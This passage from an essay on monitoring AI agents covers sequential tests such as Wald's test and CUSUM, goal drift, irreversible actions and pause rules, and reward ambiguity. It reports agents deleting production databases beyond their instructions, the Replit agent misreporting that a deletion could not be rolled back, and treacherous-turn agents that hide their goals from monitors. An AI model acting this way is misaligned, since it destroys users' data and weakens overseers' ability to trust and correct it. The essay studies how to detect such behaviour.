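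The figure of 3.3 is slightly too low because comparisons come in whole numbers. Two skipped comparisons in a row give a likelihood ratio of 64, which is short of 99, and a third raises it to 512. The exact average is about 4.1 migrations, but the false-alarm rate is only about 0.4%. Each migration has seven steps, so the company would watch nearly 30 steps to get four observations, and the agent would delete an old database at the end of each migration.

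Fixing the number of observations in advance usually means making more of them than Wald's test needs. For the weak evidence from running the check, a fixed sample with the same error rates would need about 580 migrations. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses Wald's test to check whether an agent's success rate has fallen from 90% to 80%, with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 10% miss rate. A fixed sample needs about 109 trials. The paper gives an average for Wald's test of 52 trials if the agent is still at 90% and 34 if it has fallen to 80%. The formula above gives 54 and 53, so the paper's figure of 34 looks too low, but Wald's test still needs only about half as many trials as a fixed sample.

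### A rare goal takes longer to establish

Wald's error rates do not depend on how common each goal is. If the prior for the rival goal is 1%, a likelihood ratio of 99 raises its probability only to 50%. To reach 99%, the total has to make up for the low prior as well:

required total = ln 99 + ln[(1 − prior)/prior]

The next table shows this total divided by the growth per observation, ignoring the small chance that the company stops early at the lower boundary.

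| Prior for the rival goal | Likelihood ratio needed for 99% | Comparisons needed | Runs of the check needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99 | 3.4 | 275 |
| 10% | 891 | 5.0 | 407 |
| 1% | 9,801 | 6.7 | 550 |
| 0.1% | 98,901 | 8.4 | 688 |

Once the prior is low, making it ten times lower adds about 2.3 nats to the evidence required. Gathering that much takes fewer than two more comparisons, or almost 140 more runs of the check. A low prior is therefore a serious obstacle only when the evidence is weak.

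### Choosing what to look at

Evidence from comparisons grows about 80 times as fast as evidence from running the check, so the company should look at comparisons first. The choice is harder when the best observation depends on which goal the agent has. *Sequential Design of Experiments* (Chernoff, 1959; reprinted 1992) considers a scientist who knows little at first and can choose each experiment based on earlier results.

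In his procedure, the scientist assumes that the hypothesis that currently fits best is true and picks the experiment that would produce evidence for it fastest. If there are several alternatives, the scientist increases the evidence against the one that would be hardest to rule out as fast as possible, choosing between experiments at random if necessary.

Suppose the company has time to review only one thing per migration, either whether the agent skipped the comparison or whether it opened the source code of the completion check. An agent with the rival goal opens the code half the time, and one with the intended goal opens it 1% of the time.

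| What the company reviews | Growth if rival goal is true | Growth if intended goal is true |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped comparison | 1.36 | 1.15 |
| Opened the check's code | 1.61 | 0.64 |

If the evidence so far favours the rival goal, the company should look at whether the agent opened the code. If it favours the intended goal, the company should look at the comparison, because an agent that leaves the code alone has done little to clear itself. (A company that can also alter the agent's environment has more experiments to choose from.)

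Chernoff proved that this procedure is asymptotically optimal for a finite number of hypotheses, and Albert (1961), in *The Sequential Design of Experiments for Infinitely Many States of Nature*, extended the result to infinitely many. This guarantee applies as the permitted error rates approach zero and the number of observations grows. It is less reassuring for a company that hopes to decide after four migrations, because its first guess may be wrong and may lead it to choose the wrong experiment. Meeter, Pirie and Blot (1968), in *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria*, found that minor changes to the procedure improved its results in their examples.

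### Looking after every step

People who watch a live system tend to check it often and stop when the answer seems clear. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes a team that watches a reliability dashboard and releases its agent when the number looks good enough. If the team uses a test designed for a fixed number of observations, each check is another chance to wrongly conclude that the agent is reliable, so the real error rate can far exceed the stated one.

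*Anytime-valid* tests let an observer check the evidence repeatedly and choose when to stop. Many of them use an *e-process*, a running score for the evidence against a hypothesis. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) defines it so that, if the hypothesis is true, the expected score at stopping is at most 1, whatever rule the observer uses to decide when to stop. The probability that the score for a true hypothesis ever reaches 1/α is therefore at most α.

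The score works like a gambler's winnings. Suppose the company starts with one dollar and bets against the intended goal. Its money is multiplied by 8 each time the agent skips the comparison and by 2/9 each time the agent makes it. If the agent has the intended goal, the average multiplier is 0.10 × 8 + 0.90 × 2/9 = 1, so the company cannot expect to make money. If the dollar still grows to $100, the company can reject the intended goal with a false-alarm rate of at most 1%.

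The multipliers here are the likelihood ratios from Wald's test. The advantage is that the false-alarm guarantee still holds if someone stops the run early or watches for longer than planned. Weak evidence does not accumulate any faster, however.

Researchers have recently applied these methods to language-model agents. Sadhuka and colleagues use a second model to rate an agent's work after each step, then estimate how much more likely those ratings are in runs that fail than in runs that succeed. On a set of maths problems, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 30%, their method halted failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, while the other methods they tried took at least 6.8.

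Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, tested a coding agent on longer runs. Their program learned seven rules about repeated failures, tool errors and editing activity from 180 recorded runs. At each step of a new run, it checked whether any rule applied and updated a bet, and it could stop the agent at any step from 50 to 500. It stopped only 29 of the 98 runs that would have failed, along with 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded. This reduced the text the model processed by about a third.

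Both studies test whether a run will fail, not what the agent is trying to do. Like GRAIL, the same kind of test for a rival goal would require recorded runs by agents known to have that goal.

### Dependent steps and estimated probabilities

Suppose the agent writes a script for its first migration, leaves out the comparison, and reuses the script for the next nine databases. An observer who treats these as ten independent decisions will raise 8 to the tenth power and get a likelihood ratio of over a billion. But once the agent has written the script, the later omissions are equally likely under both goals. The correct ratio is still 8, which raises a 1% prior to only 7.5%.

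The observer can avoid this error by calculating each action's probability given everything that happened before it. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) extends Wald's approach to actions that depend on the current state, and tests whether agents are following a specified policy. Sadhuka and colleagues estimate a single ratio for the whole sequence of ratings so far. Both approaches handle dependence, but the simple formula for the expected number of observations no longer applies, and a thousand steps of a software agent's log may contain only a few independent decisions.

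The company also has to estimate the probabilities, and small errors matter more when the evidence is weak. It assumed that an agent with the intended goal runs the check in 90% of migrations. If the real figure is 94%, the running total rises on average even for an agent with that goal, and Wald's test ends in a false alarm about nine times in ten instead of one time in a hundred. The estimate for the comparison can be much further off. The company assumed that agents with the intended goal skip 10% of comparisons, and the total starts to rise only if they skip more than 42%.

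Sadhuka and colleagues found that estimated ratios can break the 1/α guarantee. On two of the three datasets in their main comparison, a version of the standard threshold produced more false alarms than it should have. They therefore set the threshold from data. They recorded the highest score in each of a set of successful runs and chose a level that few of those runs exceeded. This method works for any score, but by their formula, with their settings, a 1% false-alarm rate requires at least 765 successful runs. The runs must also resemble the ones the company wants to monitor.

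### More than one rival goal

An observer who tests for 20 rival goals has 20 chances of a false alarm. Gauthier and colleagues, who test for many possible deviations at once, compensate by multiplying the threshold by the number of deviations. For the database company, this would raise the required ratio from 100 to 2,000. The observer would then need 3 more nats of evidence, or about two more comparisons if each contributes 1.36 nats.

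A rival goal is harder to distinguish from the intended one when both call for nearly the same behaviour. If an agent with the rival goal skipped the comparison 12% of the time, instead of the 10% expected under the intended goal, the evidence would grow by only 0.002 nats per migration, and the company would need to watch more than 2,000 migrations.

The observer may not know in advance how different the rival's behaviour will be, so Gauthier and colleagues spread their bet over many possible sizes of deviation. They still have to set a minimum size, because a test for arbitrarily small deviations might never end. Their upper limit on the expected detection time grows roughly as the inverse square of the deviation, so a deviation half as large may take about four times as long to detect.

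### Goals that change during the run

All of these calculations assume that the agent has one goal from start to finish. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tests this assumption in a simulated investment firm. A language model manages a portfolio for one assigned goal, either maximising profit or minimising carbon emissions, while receiving news and emails that favour the other. The *goal drift* score is the fall in the share of the budget that the agent invests in line with its assigned goal, compared with a run without this pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2.

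All four models drifted when the goal was stated plainly. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the assigned goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Stating the goal more forcefully reduced drift considerably.

In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit for a while as a means to reducing emissions, then return to reducing them directly. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always resumed buying low-emission stocks, even after 64 steps, but in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell a few of the stocks it held from the profit phase. Agents generally drifted more by failing to sell stocks than by buying the wrong ones, so an observer who recorded only purchases would have missed much of the drift.

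Arike and colleagues suspected that the models were imitating their own earlier actions. Replacing the profit-seeking phase with meaningless text of the same length mostly reduced drift. When they instead filled that phase with examples of the agent giving nonsense replies, drift grew with the number of examples. They consider this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

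Newer models drift less, at least in this environment. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure in any model tested except GPT-4o mini. When the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash usually continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a longer test that included a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 did so. An agent's good record on its own work may therefore be weak evidence of how it will behave after taking over another agent's.

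An agent can drift without adopting a new goal. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes *commitment drift*, where the goal is no longer in the text the model is working from, from *binding drift*, where the goal is still there but the model loses track of which object it applies to. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, notes that software that condenses an agent's history to save space may silently erase part of it, which is one way the goal can disappear. An observer who knows when this happens could start a new test at that point.

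Wald's test can fail completely if the agent's goal changes. If the database agent starts with the intended goal, the company will probably reach the lower boundary after about four migrations and stop watching. Even if the company keeps watching, ten good migrations will lower the total to about −11.5. An agent that then switched to the rival goal would have to complete about 12 more migrations before the total reached +4.6.

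The *cumulative sum* method, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial quality control, fixes this by resetting the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + the latest log-likelihood ratio)

Earlier good behaviour can no longer offset later evidence of a switch, so the company would detect the switch after about 3.4 migrations on average, by the same approximation as before. However, a false alarm will eventually occur if the company keeps watching. With a limit of 4.6, the average time to a false alarm is at least 99 migrations. Raising the limit to 6.9 raises that minimum to 1,000 and delays detection by fewer than two migrations.

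*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses CUSUM alarms on agents' runs. The method needs a good description of normal behaviour, and *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) points out that such a description is often impractical to get for systems that produce free text. The second paper describes *e-detectors*, which build the same kind of alarm from e-processes.

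Language models can also look for drift directly. In *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026), the two larger models that judged partial trajectories had F1 scores above 93% on every benchmark and wrongly flagged at most 4.2% of harmless runs. But if only 1% of runs drifted, about four in five alarms would be false at that 4.2% rate, even if the detector caught every run that drifted.

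## Goals that stay ambiguous until an irreversible action

Wald's test lets an observer keep watching until the evidence is strong enough, but the agent may do something irreversible first. How much an observer gains by waiting therefore depends on the order of two moments in the run. The first distinguishing action, *d*, is the first step whose probability differs substantially between the two goals. The first irreversible action, *r*, is the first step whose effects nobody can undo at acceptable cost. In the database example, d is step 6, where the agent makes or skips the comparison, and r is step 7, where it deletes the old database. (Running the check at step 5 is slightly more likely under the rival goal, but the difference is too small to count.)

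### Which comes first

When d comes before r, watching the agent can prevent the loss. The company sees whether the agent makes the comparison while the old database still exists, so it can still repair a bad copy, whatever the agent was trying to do.

Suppose instead that the company combines steps 6 and 7 into one command that deletes the old database, with an option to compare the contents first. An agent with the intended goal would usually choose that option, and an agent with the rival goal usually would not. Now d and r are the same step, so the company gets its evidence as the deletion begins.

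The deletion can also come before the check. To free disk space early, the company might have the agent delete the old database at step 6 and check the copy against a saved summary of the records at step 7. Both goals then call for the same first six steps, including the deletion. A skipped check at step 7 would be as informative about the agent's goal as before, but the company could use that information only to decide whether to trust the agent with its next database.

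In both variants, the rival goal's probability is still 1.1% when the deletion begins. In the original version, it has risen to 7.9% by then if the agent skipped the comparison.

An analyst can look for this problem before the run. If the irreversible action falls within the longest opening sequence of actions that two goals share, the agent can reach it without revealing which goal it has.

### When to pause

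Suppose the company can either let the agent continue or pause it and examine its work. Let *p* be the probability that the agent has the rival goal. Let *L* be the avoidable loss, which is the average loss that a pause would prevent if the agent does have that goal. Letting the agent continue then has an expected cost of p × L. Pausing has a cost *C*, in delay and staff time, whichever goal the agent has. The company should therefore pause if:

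p × L > C

This is the same as pausing when p is greater than C/L. If L is $1,000,000 and C is $20,000, the threshold is 2%.

| Point in the run | Rival's probability | Expected loss from continuing | Cost of pausing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After step 5 | 1.1% | 10.6 | 20 | Continue |
| After step 6, comparison made | 0.2% | 2.4 | 20 | Continue |
| After step 6, comparison skipped | 7.9% | 78.6 | 20 | Pause |

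Pausing takes much less evidence than concluding that the agent has the rival goal. Starting from a prior of 1%, the company needs a likelihood ratio of about 2 to reach the threshold for pausing, compared with 9,801 to become 99% sure.

Most of the pauses will be unnecessary, since only 76 of every 967 agents the company pauses have the rival goal. Pausing all 967 costs 19,340 and prevents losses of 76,000. Because the avoidable loss is 50 times the cost of a pause, the company could accept up to 49 needless pauses for each useful one. The actual ratio here is about 12 to one.

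The prior also affects the decision less than it affects the probability. With any prior between about 0.24% and 1.9%, the company should continue after step 5 and pause after a skipped comparison. At 0.1%, it should continue even after a skipped comparison, and at 10% it should pause before the agent has done anything unusual.

An agent with the intended goal can cause the same loss by mistake. Even if the company were certain that the agent had the intended goal, a 3% chance that the copy was faulty would justify a pause, because the expected loss would be 0.03 × 1,000 = 30. The company should therefore base its decision on the probability that continuing will cause the loss for any reason, not only on the probability that the agent has the rival goal.

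The rule depends on accurate estimates of L and C. It also treats a loss of 1,000 as 50 times as bad as a loss of 20, which understates the danger if the larger loss would bankrupt the company. Pausing can also cause irreversible harm. If the lease on the old server runs out at midnight and the hosting firm then wipes the disks, pausing the agent halfway through copying could lose the data the pause was meant to protect.

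### The value of one more observation

After step 5, the company does not have to choose between pausing and letting the agent run to the end. It can watch step 6 and then decide. The value of waiting is the expected cost of deciding now, minus the expected cost of deciding after one more observation:

value of waiting = min(pL, C) − E[min(p′L, C)]

Here p is the rival's probability now and p′ is its probability after the observation. The term min(pL, C) is the expected loss from the better choice, and E is the average over what the observer might see.

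If the company decides after step 5, its better choice is to let the agent continue, with an expected loss of 10.6. If it waits for step 6, there is a 10.7% chance that the agent skips the comparison, in which case the company pauses it and loses 20. There is an 89.3% chance that the agent makes the comparison, and continuing then has an expected loss of 2.4. Waiting therefore has an expected loss of about 4.3, which is about 6.3 less than deciding after step 5.

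An observation has no value for this decision if no possible result would change it. After step 4, the rival's probability is 1%. It rises to 1.1% if the agent runs the check in step 5 and falls to 0.5% if it does not, and the company should continue in either case. Watching step 5 gives the company a little evidence about the goal but does not help it decide whether to pause at that point.

Waiting for free information can't make the company worse off as long as nothing irreversible happens in the meantime and a pause costs the same later. This stops being true at r. If the agent has skipped a comparison, a company that waits to see whether it will delete the old database accepts an expected loss of 78.6 to avoid paying 20 for a pause. When d does not come before r, waiting cannot supply the missing evidence, and the company may do better to change the environment so that the two goals call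 for different actions earlier.

The company also needs time to react. If someone reads the log once an hour and the agent moves from step 6 to step 7 in a few seconds, the company will see the skipped comparison too late to act on it, even though d comes before r. It would in effect be deciding after step 5, and would lose the 6.3 it could have gained by waiting.

*Optimizing a Model-Agnostic Measure of Graph Counterdeceptiveness via Reattachment* (2023) presents a measure for designing road networks. It rates a network by how long an observer has to respond once a traveller's destination is clear, assuming the traveller tries to make that time as short as possible.

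### Deletions and payments in 2025 and 2026

Several AI agents have taken destructive actions that their users did not want, and reports of these cases often suggest what a person could have seen beforehand. The best-known case turned out to be reversible. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that this happened during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any change to live systems. The agent told Lemkin that he could not roll back the deletion, but he recovered the data himself. The Stack (2025) noted that Replit's introductory documentation describes a rollback feature that covers database changes.

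Any change to live data would have been a warning sign during the freeze, but the reported change was the deletion itself, so the warning came too late. If nobody had been able to recover the data, d and r would have coincided. Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its claim about the rollback or not known that the feature existed. When he questioned the agent, it said it had panicked after some queries came back empty. A language model's explanation of its own past action is weak evidence, but it's hard to name a rival goal that deleting the database would have served.

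In February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev had more warning. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (Grigorev, 2026) describes how he used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up a new website with Terraform. Terraform creates and removes cloud infrastructure according to a *state file*, which lists what it manages. Grigorev had left the state file on his old computer, so Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began creating duplicates. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates.

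While the agent was doing this, Grigorev gave it an archive from the old computer and did not notice when it replaced the current state file with the old one. The agent then said it would run "terraform destroy" because it would be cleaner to remove the resources with the program that had created them. Grigorev found this logical and let it go ahead. The command deleted the live platform for his courses, including two and a half years of homework and projects, along with the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that he could not see and restored it 24 hours later.

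The agent's stated reason fits the intended goal, and the agent had earlier advised the user not to combine the new website with the existing infrastructure. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake. An observer looking only for signs of a rival goal would have had no reason to pause the agent, despite good reason to check what the command would delete.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its live database in April 2026 when a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted a storage volume. The agent had found mismatched credentials and was trying to fix the problem, but nobody had asked it to delete the volume. According to Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups, which were on the same volume. The agent later told the company's founder it had guessed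 that the deletion would affect only the test environment.

The agent had used an access token it found on the user's machine, which gave it control of everything in the user's account with the cloud provider, Railway. A person watching might have noticed this before the deletion, but would have had to act quickly. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the agent judged the deletion a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated. He writes for Railway, which has an interest in how people explain the incident. He also reports that Railway has since recovered all the data, although Jacobs had described several months of it as permanently lost.

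Payments can be harder to reverse. Also in February 2026, Lobstar Wilde, a cryptocurrency trading agent, received a message from a stranger asking for money for an uncle's medical treatment. The agent sent its entire holding of one token, worth about $250,000 according to ForkLog and about $440,000 according to Chloe (2026), who writes for a cryptocurrency news site. It later posted that it had meant to send $4. Its assigned task was to turn $50,000 into $1 million, and giving the tokens away does not serve that goal or any obvious alternative. Chloe blames the agent's unreliable record of its own state, among other weaknesses. If so, the transfer was a mistake. Before the transfer, an observer would have seen only the stranger's request, which would have been the same whatever the agent's goal.

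In October 2026, a Swedish television show lost an entire finished season, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. A Swedish newspaper's sources said an AI agent deleted it, while the broadcaster blamed "the human factor". The backup system had failed, so the makers have to edit the season again from the surviving raw footage. Nobody has reported what the agent's task was, so it is impossible to say whether the agent had a wrong goal or made a mistake.

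In the four cases with a reported task, a mistake is the more likely explanation, which suggests that companies should allow for ordinary mistakes when they decide whether to pause an agent. The cases do not show how common rival goals are, because a handful of incidents that made the news is not a representative sample.

### Judging whether an action can be undone

A command's name doesn't reliably show whether the command can be reversed. At the time of the PocketOS incident, Railway customers who deleted a volume through the company's website had 48 hours to cancel the deletion. But when a program requested the deletion, as the agent did, the volume was deleted immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions requested by programs.

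Such a delay moves r later without changing anything the agent does. If the database company's server kept deleted databases for 48 hours, the irreversible moment would come two days after step 7, and staff could compare the two databases in the meantime. They would have to remember to do so, because the deletion would become permanent without any further action by the agent.

Some actions are irreversible only in combination. Suppose the old database had one backup. The agent could delete either the database or the backup without losing any data, because the other copy would remain. Deleting the second copy would be irreversible. In Grigorev's case, replacing the state file did no damage by itself, and "terraform destroy" would have removed the duplicates if the newer file had still been in place. An observer who approves each command separately can miss this, so it helps to check before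 each deletion what other copies remain and whether the same command could destroy them.

The agent's own assessment is not enough to establish whether an action can be undone. Replit's agent said that its deletion was irreversible when it was not, and the PocketOS agent wrongly assumed that its deletion would affect only the test environment. It is also uncertain whether a backup works until someone has restored it. Grigorev now has a program that restores a copy of his database every night and checks it with a simple query.

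Even a successful recovery may not undo everything. While PocketOS was without its data, the founder spent hours helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, and they could not get that time back once the data was recovered. Calling an action "reversible" should therefore include an estimate of the losses that remain even if it is reversed and a deadline for reversing it, and the pause rule should count those losses. If the database company made a tested backup before step 7, the avoidable loss might fall from 1,000 to 50, for a day of repairs. The threshold for pausing would then rise from 2% to 40%, and a skipped comparison would no longer justify a pause.

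*Agentic AI needs an undo button* (2026), an opinion piece in The Business Times, argues that recoverability should determine how much autonomy companies give their agents. The pause rule supports this up to a point, because an agent can continue with more doubt about its goal when the avoidable loss is smaller. However, payments, sent emails and leaked records are hard to make recoverable, because undoing them depends on other people.

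### Agents with a reason to wait

So far, the database agent has not tried to hide its goal. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom described an agent that cooperates while it is weak, because it expects people to stop it otherwise, and pursues its own goal once it is too strong for them to stop. He called this change the *treacherous turn*. Such an agent can have the rival goal throughout, unlike an agent whose goal drifts during the run.

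For an observer, every step before the decisive one therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The agent makes the comparison as often as an agent with the intended goal would, so d is no earlier than r. If the prior probability that the agent is of this kind is 1%, the probability is still 1% just before the deletion. If the threshold is 2%, the company should then let the agent continue. If the avoidable loss were 10,000 instead of 1,000, the threshold would be 0.2%, and the company should pause before every such deletion, however good the agent's behaviour had been, because the decision depends only on the prior and the stakes.

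In some settings, even an agent that tries to hide its goal must reveal it before the end. In *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017), Masters and Sardina study an agent travelling across a map towards one of several destinations. They call a point on its path deceptive if an observer would consider some other destination at least as likely as the real one. After the *last deceptive point*, the observer would always consider the real destination the most likely.

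Their observer uses a simplified version of Ramírez and Geffner's method with equal priors. For this observer, the map itself limits how late the last deceptive point can be. With one other possible destination, no path can be deceptive within this distance of the real one:

[c(real, other) + c(start, real) − c(start, other)] / 2

Here c is the length of the shortest route between two places. If there are several other destinations, the limit is the smallest of the results.

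In the airport example, the domestic gates are six steps from the entrance, the international gates are seven, and the two sets of gates are five steps apart. A passenger bound for the domestic gates must therefore reveal that destination at least (5 + 6 − 7)/2 = 2 steps before arriving, even if they first wander around the terminal for an hour. Worst-case distinctiveness counts the steps an agent has taken, but the distance remaining is more useful to an observer who wants to act before the agent arrives.

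The limit does not help if both goals lead to the same place, because the distance between the destinations is then zero, and so is the result of the formula. The database agent deletes the old database under both goals, so an agent with the rival goal does not have to reveal that goal before the deletion.

Masters and Sardina also show that ambiguity can last nearly as long when nobody intends it. They found an ordinary shortest path for each of 50 route-finding problems on video game maps, each with four possible destinations, and tested each path at several points before the limit. A tenth of the way to the limit, 78% of the paths were deceptive in their sense, compared with 40% at the halfway point and 12% at 99%. An observer cannot conclude that an agent is hiding its goal just because the goal is still unclear late in the run.

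Their naive observer does not expect anyone to mislead her. A more suspicious observer would give less weight to movement towards the wrong destination, but she could not tell from this alone which of the other destinations was right.

### The option that nobody can safely test

If an agent might be waiting for a particular opportunity, one way to test it is to provide that opportunity and see what it does. The company could do this with a disposable copy of its database, but the test is not feasible when the opportunity is control over the world. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith ties a "first critical try" to the first point, if there is one, when AI systems have a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning roughly that they could kill or disempower all humans if they tried.

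Carlsmith worries that nobody can test whether an AI would use this advantage by giving it the chance, because a failed test would be the catastrophe itself. Developers have to infer what it would do from situations where a bad choice does limited damage. He considers it an open question whether its behaviour in those situations would generalise well.

*A Closer Look at Before and After*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more pessimistic. It argues that an AI that people can safely test does not think it has a realistic chance of taking over, whereas the AI that matters does. It accepts that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try, but says they do so using strong theories and reliable tools that AI developers lack.

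Critics object that developers will make many attempts to align general AI systems before any system could overpower humanity. Each attempt would provide evidence about the next, slightly stronger system, so developers would have more than one try. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* responds with the example of the Mars Observer, a space probe that failed on its way to Mars. Engineers had learned a great deal from earlier missions, but none of those missions had been exactly like this one, and the lessons did not prevent the failure.

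The two positions differ mainly over how similar the last safe test is to the first dangerous situation. If the agent's opportunities improve gradually, a tendency to exploit them may show up while the damage is still small. But an agent that chooses to wait for a much better opportunity will reveal very little of that tendency when it is given small ones.

Waiting is also risky for the agent, because its developers may retrain or replace it before it acts. Suppose it has a 10% chance of success if it acts now and a 50% chance if it waits, but a 90% chance of being replaced in the meantime. Waiting then gives it only a 5% chance overall, so it does better by acting now. Agents in this position would tend to reveal their goals early, in attempts that mostly fail. This argument does not apply to an agent that expects to remain in use for long enough, or to one that expects its successors to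 share its goal.

Another objection, which is correct, is that good behaviour can never count against the hypothesis that an agent is waiting, but it doesn't count in favour of it either. Suppose the company divides its 1% prior into 0.9% for agents that pursue the rival goal openly, with the probabilities used so far, and 0.1% for agents that behave as intended until a decisive moment. After one migration in which the agent runs the check and makes the comparison, the probability that it is openly pursuing the rival goal falls to 0.2%. After ten, that probability is practically zero, while the probability that the agent is waiting is still 0.1%. At 0.1%, a pause that costs 20 is justified before the deletion only if the avoidable loss is more than 20,000.

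## Goals that no amount of watching in one environment can separate

Some pairs of goals would lead an agent to act the same way in every state of its environment, so an observer who waits there for a revealing action will never see one. This limits *inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to recover a reward function from observed behaviour, because many reward functions can make the same policy optimal.

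### Many rewards for one policy

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began by describing every reward function that makes a given policy optimal. Suppose the reward depends only on the state. The agent then gets the same reward for its present state whatever it does, so only the value of the next state can favour one action over another. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the resulting condition, which must hold in every state:

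E[V(next state) | the policy's action] ≥ E[V(next state) | any other action]

Here V(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from state *s* onwards if it follows the policy, with later rewards discounted by a factor of γ per step.

If the reward is zero everywhere, or any other constant, all policies do equally well, so the reward fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell call this problem of having many solutions *degeneracy*. They suggest choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, which a computer can find efficiently. But the agent's behaviour doesn't show that its goal is the one with the widest margin.

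### Moving a reward to a different step

Ruling out constant rewards does not solve the problem. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a large family of changes to a reward function that never affect the optimal policy. Give each state *s* any number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and add the following amount to the reward for each move from *s* to *s′*:

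F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is *potential-based shaping*. For example, a courier at a depot can either take a small parcel straight to a customer or go to a warehouse, collect a large parcel and deliver that instead. The courier can also wait at the warehouse, and the job ends when the courier reaches the customer. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potentials be 2 for the depot, 10 for the warehouse and 0 for the customer.

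| Move | Paid on delivery | Shaping term | Paid on collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to warehouse | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 | 7 |
| Depot to customer | 5 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 3 |
| Wait at warehouse | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | −1 |
| Warehouse to customer | 10 | 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |

A courier paid on delivery gets 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 by going through the warehouse and 5 by going straight to the customer. A courier paid on collection gets 7 and 3 for the same two routes. Both couriers go to the warehouse and leave at once. Along any route, all the potentials except the one at the start cancel, so shaping lowers the value of every plan from the depot by 2.

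The two couriers would still behave alike if someone changed the roads, although an observer might conclude that one wants to deliver parcels and the other wants to reach the warehouse. A courier who actually values reaching the warehouse would behave differently from both. Suppose this courier gets a reward of 8 for going there, 3 for going straight to the customer, 0 for waiting and 1 for the final delivery. The next table compares the values of starting towards the warehouse and going straight to the customer.

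| Situation | Paid on delivery | Paid on collection | Fond of the warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 9 or 5: warehouse | 7 or 3: warehouse | 8.9 or 3: warehouse |
| The warehouse door locks behind the courier | 0 or 5: customer | −2 or 3: customer | 8 or 3: warehouse |
| γ is 0.25 instead of 0.9 | 2.5 or 5: customer | 7 or 3: warehouse | 8.25 or 3: warehouse |

Ambiguity is harmless if the candidate rewards lead to the same behaviour everywhere the agent might operate, as payment on delivery and payment on collection do while γ stays at 0.9. It is dangerous if the agent's behaviour would be the same only in the environment where it was observed, as with the courier who is fond of the warehouse, or with CoinRun before the coin moved.

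Ng, Harada and Russell also prove that any change to the rewards, other than shaping and multiplying them all by a positive number, can alter the optimal policy in some environment. An observer therefore has to know something about where the agent will work before treating any other difference as harmless.

### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which differences between reward functions remain undetectable with unlimited data of a given kind. Some of their results are:

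| Data | Differences between rewards that it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| A Boltzmann agent's action probabilities in every state | Shaping, and redistribution between the possible outcomes of an action |
| Unlimited trajectories of a Boltzmann agent | The same, plus any change to the reward for moves the agent can never reach |
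| Unlimited trajectories of an optimal agent | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states it visits, with great freedom elsewhere |
| Noisy comparisons between stretches of behaviour | Only changes to the reward for impossible moves |

An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its goal than one that never does. An optimal agent shows only which action is best, while a Boltzmann agent's action probabilities also show how much better it is, if the observer knows β. The noisy comparisons are informative for the same reason, but they have to come from someone who judges by the true reward. An agent with a rival goal might answer dishonestly if asked to compare.

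*Redistribution* matters when an action has several possible outcomes. Suppose a command succeeds half the time. A reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure has the same average as a reward of 5 for either outcome, so an agent with either reward will prefer the command to a safe alternative worth 4. If the success rate falls to 10%, the averages become 1 and 5, and only the agent that gets 5 for either outcome will use the command.

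Skalse and colleagues show that if an action's outcome probabilities change in a new environment, then for any average value we choose, some reward function fits all the old data and gives the action that value in the new environment. Such a reward function can be built by shifting reward between the action's outcomes while keeping its average under the old probabilities the same. This is impossible if the reward depends only on the state and the action.

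Whether the remaining differences matter depends on the use. Let *f* be the data that a reward function R would produce, and let *g* be what the observer wants to calculate from it, such as the agent's policy in another environment. The data are sufficient if, for every pair of reward functions:

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

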